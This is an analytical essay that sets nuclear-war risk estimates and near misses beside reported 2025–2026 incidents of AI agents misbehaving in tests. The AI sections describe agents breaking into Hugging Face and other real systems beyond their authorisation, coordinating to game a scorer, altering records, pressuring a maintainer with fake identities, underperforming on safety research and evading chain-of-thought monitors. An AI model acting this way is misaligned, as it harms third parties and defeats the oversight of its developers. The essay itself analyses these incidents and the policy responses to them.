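The best data are on American false alarms. From 1977 to 1983, officers held 43 to 255 conferences a year about possible threats, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's rates are similar and that neither country's rates have changed much since.

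The data on what leaders would do are far worse. According to the *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the model's estimate for calm periods relies on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not launch. The statistical method used turns that single case into an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis, the model had no cases and treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. These averages mostly reflect a lack of information. If the true chance in calm periods were 1 percent, that part of the risk would be more than thirty times lower. However, a clear majority launched in the virtual-reality experiment, which is some reason not to assume a very low probability.

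Decision time also has a large effect. The model assumes that in a crisis, an alarm that officers have not explained in time may count as a sign of attack. If officers need *y* minutes on average to explain an alarm and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*). With a typical *y* of 3.5 minutes and 16 minutes to decide, this chance is about 1 percent. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave practically no time, so every alarm would remain unexplained. At the average rate in the data, each country would have about eight such alarms in a three-week crisis. Moving submarines away from the coasts therefore greatly lowers the estimate, but only if the other country believes they have moved.

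The danger may also be concentrated in crises. Under the model's assumptions, the two countries spend less than 0.2 percent of the time in a crisis, but crises account for roughly half of the risk in the version where leaders might launch at any time. That result depends on the guess about how leaders would behave in a crisis, but it supports the view that a few weeks are far more dangerous than the yearly average would suggest.

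Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years without a war from 1975, when they assume the present warning systems began, to 2012. This record rules out a yearly risk above about 8 percent. Their averages pass this test easily, but almost any estimate would. They advise readers to focus more on the ranges and trends than on particular numbers.

### Why a longer list of close calls may not help

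Baum and colleagues try to cover every way a nuclear war could start. In six of their fourteen scenarios, a government knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first, after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis gets out of hand on purpose or by mistake. In the other eight, a government wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun, perhaps because of a technical fault, a military exercise or an accidental explosion. The total rate of nuclear war is

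λ_T*P*_T + λ_F*P*_F,

where λ_T is the yearly number of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike and *P*_T is the chance that one of them does. λ_F and *P*_F are the same quantities for false beliefs about an attack. International tension can raise all four numbers at once, so a year with a serious crisis may be much more dangerous than several slightly tense ones.

They also list 60 historical incidents, including the nuclear war of 1945. They give no probability because they think an estimate would take a lot of guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. It would depend on how close the incidents came to war, which historians disagree about.

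Counting the incidents doesn't get around this problem. None of the 13 cases in the Chatham House study led to nuclear war, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 15 chance of doing so. Thirteen incidents in 81 years is 0.16 a year, and multiplying the two gives about a 1.1 percent chance of war a year. The other 59 incidents on Baum and colleagues' list occurred more often, at 0.73 a year, but the same rule gives the next one only a 1 in 61 chance of leading to war. The product is 1.2 percent a year, almost the same as the estimate from the quiet years alone.

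A longer list of past incidents makes incidents look more common but makes each one look less likely to lead to war, and the two effects cancel out. They partly cancel out in Barrett and colleagues' model, where halving the number of past false alarms cuts the estimated risk by less than half because it also leaves fewer examples of alarms that officers stopped in time.

Andrew Bennett, a political scientist at Georgetown, hopes a more complete list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on the risk, but accepts that case studies can't produce precise estimates and that secrecy biases the lists. By the calculation above, a more complete list would help only if somebody could also judge how likely each incident was to end in war.

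### What experts and forecasters expect

The largest recent survey on nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 experienced forecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist said 5 percent and the median forecaster 1 percent. If the risk is the same each year, these answers imply about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. Both are below Hellman's current range, partly because he estimates by order of magnitude and partly because his intuition about the lower limit differs from the respondents'.

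The same institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that covered both nuclear weapons and AI. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The participants included specialists and superforecasters (people who had done very well in earlier forecasting competitions).

| Median forecast by 2100 | Specialists in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
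| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Specialists gave higher figures than superforecasters for every danger. Specialists may know more about the danger they study, or people who worry about a danger may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The AI specialists' estimate of an AI catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters' estimate, while the nuclear specialists' estimate of a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters'. The nuclear and AI specialists were different people, so comparing their answers shows less about the dangers than comparing the superforecasters' answers. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but that extinction was more likely from AI than from nuclear war.

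The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT came out, so its AI forecasts are now old. They also combine guesses about when powerful AI will arrive with guesses about what it will do, and participants had no long run of similar events to learn from for either.

Two years earlier, in *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. His nuclear figure is close to the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, although he also counted an unrecoverable collapse. His AI figure is more than three times the AI specialists' estimate of extinction and about 25 times the superforecasters'. Ord presented these as rough judgements, and they now matter mainly because many later writers cited them.

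In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Barrett and colleagues used the answers to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism, but they suspect that the answer options led the experts to choose higher numbers than they truly believed.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Simon Beard, a Cambridge researcher on human extinction, compared four estimates, including Hellman's and Barrett and colleagues'. He concluded "with some confidence" that the chance of nuclear war is around 0.1 percent a year, and that it could be considerably higher. That confidence is hard to justify, because one estimate covered only crises like the Cuban missile crisis, another only wars between the United States and Russia, and a third only wars that might cause extinction. The estimates also aren't independent, since Barrett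 and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman.

Congress ordered the National Academies to study how to assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Their 2023 report reviewed the methods and their limits but gave no overall probability of war. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of an earlier study at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Scouras writes that historical cases, expert judgement and risk models all contribute something, but that none is enough alone. Researchers at RAND found that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

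Uncertainty about the total risk also makes it harder to choose policies. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that analysts often don't know whether a measure such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the overall risk. For example, a model of false alarms alone can't show how de-alerting would affect the risk of a deliberate attack.

The models are more useful for finding where a system might fail. Hellman points out that risk analysis has revealed unforeseen failures in nuclear reactors and space systems. The finding that decision time matters a great deal holds whether the yearly risk is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, so a government could act on it without knowing which estimate is right.

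### Whether the risk of accidental war has fallen

Some analysts think the risk of accidental war has fallen greatly since the Cold War. Engineers have fixed the faults behind the known false alarms, the arsenals are much smaller, and the best-known alarm to reach a head of state happened more than thirty years ago.

Barrett and colleagues note that part of this apparent improvement may come from secrecy, because NORAD stopped releasing figures on false alarms in the mid-1980s. Surprising errors still happen, as with the misplaced warheads in 2007 and the lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010, though neither was a false alarm.

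Political conditions have clearly worsened. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, thought the yearly risk had certainly dropped after 1990 but might have risen again as US-Russian relations deteriorated. He also worried that more accurate submarine missiles, which can reach most silos in 7 to 13 minutes, would give leaders less time to think. In 2013 Barrett and colleagues suspected the crisis rate they used was too high, because it came mostly from the Cold War. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakens that reason for lowering it. China's new warning system could add another source of false alarms. If it carried as much risk as the American and Russian systems each do, the total risk would rise by half.

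A given warning system is probably less likely to produce a false alarm now than in 1980, but officers and leaders may be more inclined to believe one than they were in 1995. The overall risk is probably lower than in October 1962 and higher than in the late 1990s. Nobody has the data to say whether it is below the Cold War average.

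## Incident reports from AI systems in 2025 and 2026

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far barely helps us estimate the risk of one. Smaller failures are more informative, and AI developers reported many in 2026, mostly cases of agents doing things nobody had authorised.

In an early case from December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections to outside computers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes this case and cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Like NORAD's count of 20,784 routine conferences, this figure depends heavily on what people choose to count.

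### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It left off many of the safeguards on its public products to measure what the models could do.

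The agents got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They shared information on an improvised message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

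OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so most never took part. Those that did usually had an impossible task. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

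Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had produced them, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

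Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission during training, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found they already had been. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

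OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because many agents' runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at the same time. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and staff began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

OpenAI has since isolated its test computers more strictly. It also requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning (the chain of thought) whenever its more capable models use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An AI developer has an easier choice than a nuclear commander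 when an alarm is unexplained, because stopping takes time and money but doesn't start a war.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to examine the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

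In this incident, real companies appeared in what was meant to be a simulation. This was the reverse of NORAD's error in November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on its live display.

One of the three models involved, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of company data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

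Nobody noticed the earliest of these incidents for about three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and halted all cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and disclosed them on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Security systems at the public software registry had removed the malicious package after about an hour, without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

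Anthropic promised to monitor its tests more closely and add more checks on the companies that run them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system.

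Anthropic considers the July cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This is convincing where a model had no good reason to doubt what the instructions said, but less so for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

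In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It published its findings on 4 August, according to RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026).

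### The Medicare portal and other late disclosures

Much less is publicly known about an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access in June to non-public data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian retelling of a Science Focus article, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected. This second-hand account is weak evidence about what the agent did or how serious the incident was.

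*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public disclosure page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. OpenAI did not name the government, so this may be separate from the Medicare case. In another, on 26 June, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

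Some cases became public without OpenAI's help. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, and that OpenAI had privately notified dozens of organisations. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that every large developer faces the same risks. No court has tested these claims yet, but if the figure of 80 is even roughly right, the public list of incidents is far from complete.

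Some misbehaviour involves no break-in or theft, so a monitor watching for stolen data would not detect it. On 4 November OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes did less work on AI safety research than on other research, without telling the user. Staff first noticed this on 20 August. One researcher's project had made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes how OpenAI then tested the model on pairs of technically identical tasks, presenting one of each pair as safety research and the other as work on improving AI capabilities. The model earned 10 percent of the available marks on the safety versions and 16 percent on the others. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation and found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research.

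### Pauses and a shelved release

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It had earlier suspended an internal deployment while it built new safeguards, and the blogger thezvi praised that decision in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools after another agent got past internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

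These pauses are some evidence against the view that competing companies cannot slow down. NORAD, by contrast, had to keep its warning system running while engineers looked for the faulty chip. But OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in its safety report that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some. This is worrying because such monitoring was one of OpenAI's main fixes after July.

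### How the record compares with the nuclear one

The table shows that people recognised the nuclear false alarms far faster than most of the AI incidents. The time given for the Hugging Face case starts at the break-in on 11 July, although OpenAI had seen the first signs in May.

| Event | Time until those responsible recognised it | Time from then until it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Test data on NORAD's display, 1979 | Under 6 minutes | Days |
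| Nuclear warheads flown by mistake, 2007 | About 36 hours | Days |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's earliest case in its July report | About 3 months | 6 days |
| AISI's test runs | 3 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI agent's use of a cryptocurrency wallet | More than 2 months | 2 to 6 weeks |

The comparison with false alarms is a little unfair to the AI developers. A false warning of attack appears on the screens of officers whose job is to judge it, whereas an agent's unauthorised action may be buried in thousands of pages of records. The warheads flown from Minot in 2007 are a closer match, since nobody was looking for a mistake there either. Even so, that mistake went unnoticed for 36 hours, which is much shorter than three months.

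People can also suspect AI of causing failures that have other explanations. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

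The reported harm in the AI cases was limited to things like stolen credentials, exposed data and repair costs. The nuclear false alarms did no direct harm, but the weapon accidents killed airmen and contaminated land at Palomares and Thule.

AI companies have generally disclosed the incidents they investigated within days or weeks of recognising them. Many details of nuclear incidents, including the six-second false display of May 1980, took decades to come out. Newspapers reported the November 1979 alarm almost at once, but the internal documents took decades. Most of the AI transcripts are still private, so historians could face a similar wait for them.

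Independent investigation is limited in both records. Hart and Goldwater, who were outside NORAD, published counts of its warning conferences. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which is unusually generous access for a private company. However, OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or the later compromise of its own systems. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worrying that companies might stop inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

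A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. OpenAI has since begun a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to its internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material.

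### Are these precursors of a catastrophe?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes such cases as "significant loss of control events". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

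Their case is based on what the agents did in real systems. Agents exceeded their authority and affected organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Some continued after recognising that the target was real or the action unauthorised. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The behaviour also had causes that could recur in stronger models. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some forms of cheating and that agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks.

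Sceptics can point out that in the tests the developers had switched off or left out safeguards, told the models to attack something, and in several cases made configuration mistakes. OpenAI found that its public ChatGPT set-up can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

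Misconfiguration explains only some of the incidents. AISI had wrongly led some agents to believe that there was no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Incidents that involve a configuration mistake are still relevant, because a safety system has to cope with its operators' mistakes.

It is also hard to tell how common the behaviour is, because the only usable counts come from very different tests.

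| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions in real systems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review, several Claude models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's test was about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. AISI used one difficult exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic examined many kinds of test, so neither figure is a general rate for AI agents. Nobody has published a comparable count for ordinary use. OpenAI has disclosed only that it launched "tens of thousands" of agents in July.

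The two sides may also mean different things by "precursor". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a strict definition for power plants. After an event, its analysts calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. They count the event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million.

In the Hugging Face incident, the remaining steps to catastrophe would include the agents surviving an attempt to shut them down, gaining control of something that could cause mass harm, and using it. There is no public evidence that they got that far. The problem was mainly that OpenAI had lost track of the agents. Most of them stopped when their runs ended, and OpenAI could shut down the rest once it knew what was happening.

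Nobody has a defensible probability for the remaining steps, so the incidents don't meet the commission's standard. They are precursors in the weaker sense that they contain the early steps of a plausible route to catastrophe. That is a good reason to fix the faults, as near misses are in other hazardous work, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is close. The chance of the later steps could change quickly as models improve. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, which is encouraging, but OpenAI's newest is better at evading its monitors.

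### What reporting laws would add

Companies volunteered most of this evidence. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six initial reports, is also voluntary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Three laws now require the developers of the most powerful models to do some reporting.

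| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
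| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours |

These laws might not have covered the incidents of July 2026. Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so under California's SB 53 OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it counted as deception. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tried to alter records of their actions, but they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the deception clause did not apply.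 Anthropic's three cases fit the clause even less well.

The European code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category closer to the Hugging Face attack. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the main model in the attack was internal.

Mandatory reports could reveal incidents that companies would rather not disclose, and a fixed definition of an incident would make years easier to compare. California must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, but it exempts the individual reports from public-records requests. Outside researchers may therefore see totals without learning what kept each incident from becoming worse.

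The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the three months that Anthropic took to notice its earliest case. None of the three laws requires companies to report how many runs passed without incident. Without that number, a rise in reports could mean that agents are misbehaving more often, or only that companies are running more of them.

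## Arguments by analogy: what is inferred about AI and where the comparison fails

AI companies have only a few years of incidents to learn from, so many people who worry about AI catastrophe also draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that make this comparison and sorts them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history the works use | Example of a lesson for AI |
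|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | The discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project and the first plans for international control | Secrecy will not keep rivals far behind for long |
| International security | Deterrence, arms races and limits on the spread of weapons | Control advanced computer chips as governments control bomb material |
| International institutions and treaties | The International Atomic Energy Agency and arms control | Do not simply copy the agency |
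| Domestic safety rules | The regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show in advance that a risk is below a set limit |

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even if nobody wants to copy a nuclear institution, in reply to critics, who often reject such lessons because the two technologies are so different. The comparison gives researchers a precise vocabulary for rivalry between states and examples of plans that have already failed. The United States proposed one such plan, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. It would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Researchers at RAND conclude that a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead will also look unfair to its rivals. The episode can also make bold proposals seem less absurd, since governments seriously discussed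 giving up control of the bomb.

Hardly any of this literature seems to draw on false alarms or weapon accidents. No title in Hatz's reference list mentions either subject, though the list doesn't show which entries are the 43 works. The closest are Ding's (2024) study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals and a study by Ortega (2025) that covers incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation. Hatz may have missed some relevant works, because the search terms she gives as examples, such as "arms control" and "IAEA", have little to do with accidents. Maas's 2018 paper on normal AI accidents is not on the list. Still, the best-known versions of the argument from luck, which uses the near misses most directly, are in talks, essays and commemorations.

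### The argument from luck

In his 2015 talk, Tegmark said that without the heroism of people like Petrov and Arkhipov, a global nuclear war might already have happened. He thinks people may get only one chance with nuclear weapons or strong AI, whereas with fire they made mistakes and then invented the fire extinguisher. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made a similar argument in their 2023 overview of AI risks. Some people who worry about AI observe 26 September, the date of the Soviet false alarm, as Petrov Day.

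The argument's historical premises are that nuclear war nearly happened several times and that chance or one person's good judgement prevented it. A further premise is that nobody can count on either to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the conclusion is that people should build safeguards that would work without either.

The historical premises are the weakest part of the argument. Petrov could not launch anything, and Arkhipov's role on the submarine is uncertain. Petrov's job was to judge the alarm, and he reported it to his superiors as false. Tegmark is wrong that Petrov decided not to pass it on. Tegmark says that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol, but one programmed to discount an attack by only five missiles would also have reported a false alarm.

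The conclusion holds even without the dramatic version. Suppose there were five crises, each with a 10 percent chance of war. There would be a 59 percent chance of all five ending peacefully, so that outcome would be weak evidence that the safeguards were good enough. If people cannot tell whether skill or luck kept the peace, and being wrong could kill millions, it is sensible to plan as if luck played a part.

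The story's implications for safeguards are less clear. Tegmark takes it as a reason to keep people in nuclear decisions. But Petrov believed that another officer would have reported an attack. If he was right, having a human there was not enough, because the outcome depended on who was on duty. A better lesson may be that a person is a useful safeguard only if they have enough time, some independent information and permission to say no.

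In the AI incidents of 2026, the person most like Petrov was the software maintainer who refused to accept an agent's malicious code. Most of the incidents had no such person, and often there was no alarm early enough for anyone to assess. Relying on individual judgement would therefore be even riskier with AI than with nuclear weapons, unless developers first build alarms that reach somebody in time.

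### The argument from restraint

The same history can also make people optimistic. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, backed opposite sides in wars and owned tens of thousands of warheads, but neither used one against the other. If fear of the consequences made their leaders careful, it may make today's leaders careful with AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point to the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

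The usual reply is that fear of retaliation affects only people who are deciding whether to attack. It doesn't stop a switch from short-circuiting or an AI agent from pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

This reply is mostly right, but it overlooks an indirect effect of fearing war, which gives governments a reason to pay for better safeguards and to think hard before they respond to an alarm. Careful thought helps in the nuclear case because somebody still has to decide whether to launch after a false alarm. An AI system that disabled a country's power grid would do the damage itself, and there might be no later decision for a careful leader to get right. The record of restraint is therefore encouraging about wars over AI and governments using AI as a weapon, but much less relevant to misalignment or to misuse by people who don't fear retaliation.

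Fear of losing control of their own system might also restrain governments from racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this with a simple game. Each outcome has a number for how good it is for a country, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome | Usual argument for racing | Revised values |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
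| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the usual argument, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff from racing is 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower both payoffs for racing because a race makes catastrophe more likely and the winner might not gain lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

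That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Even with the revised values, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so the table could still lead a nervous government to race. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, which they argue for but cannot demonstrate. Nuclear restraint had a firmer basis because the prospect of retaliation made attacking a bad choice even for a government with no trust in its rival.

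### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to give AI rivals a similar reason to hold back. Hendrycks also led the 2023 overview, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. A government believes that a rival's superintelligence would either let the rival dominate it or escape control and endanger everyone.
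2. It watches the rival's largest AI projects for signs that one of them is getting close.
3. If it sees such signs, it sabotages the project, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres.
4. The rival expects this and decides not to make the attempt.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a broader version of this arrangement and suggests that it may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. The report's precedents are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's, which built nuclear weapons anyway. These cases show that governments will sabotage a project they fear. But deterrence is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary, and in these cases the threat of sabotage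 was either absent or not enough to deter the project.

MAIM also reverses a basic condition of nuclear deterrence, which is most stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack. MAIM instead requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable. A country that protected its data centres very well might make its rivals suspicious of what it planned to do there. Hatz describes a 2022 chapter by Baum and colleagues that also starts from deterrence but makes the opposite proposal, which is to protect important AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks it.

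False alarms would be a problem for MAIM, as they are for launch on warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence agency assesses ten large foreign projects a year and has a 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for a bid for superintelligence. It would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 92 percent chance in five years. Most of these false alarms need not be disastrous, because analysts would probably have weeks or months to check a suspicion, and covert sabotage of a data centre might not kill anyone. In these respects MAIM is safer than launch on warning.

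MAIM is more dangerous than nuclear deterrence in another respect, because a government may not be able to wait for certainty before it acts. A country can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate from its submarines, but on MAIM's assumptions, it may be unable to respond once a rival has superintelligence. A government that discovered a rival's project late would therefore be under pressure to act on weak evidence.

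A government could also mistake an accident for sabotage. After the outages of November 2026, which had ordinary causes, a member of the US cabinet repeated a suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Under MAIM, officials would have to consider a foreign attack whenever an important data centre failed. Covert sabotage is meant to look like a fault, so an innocent rival would struggle to prove that it was not responsible.

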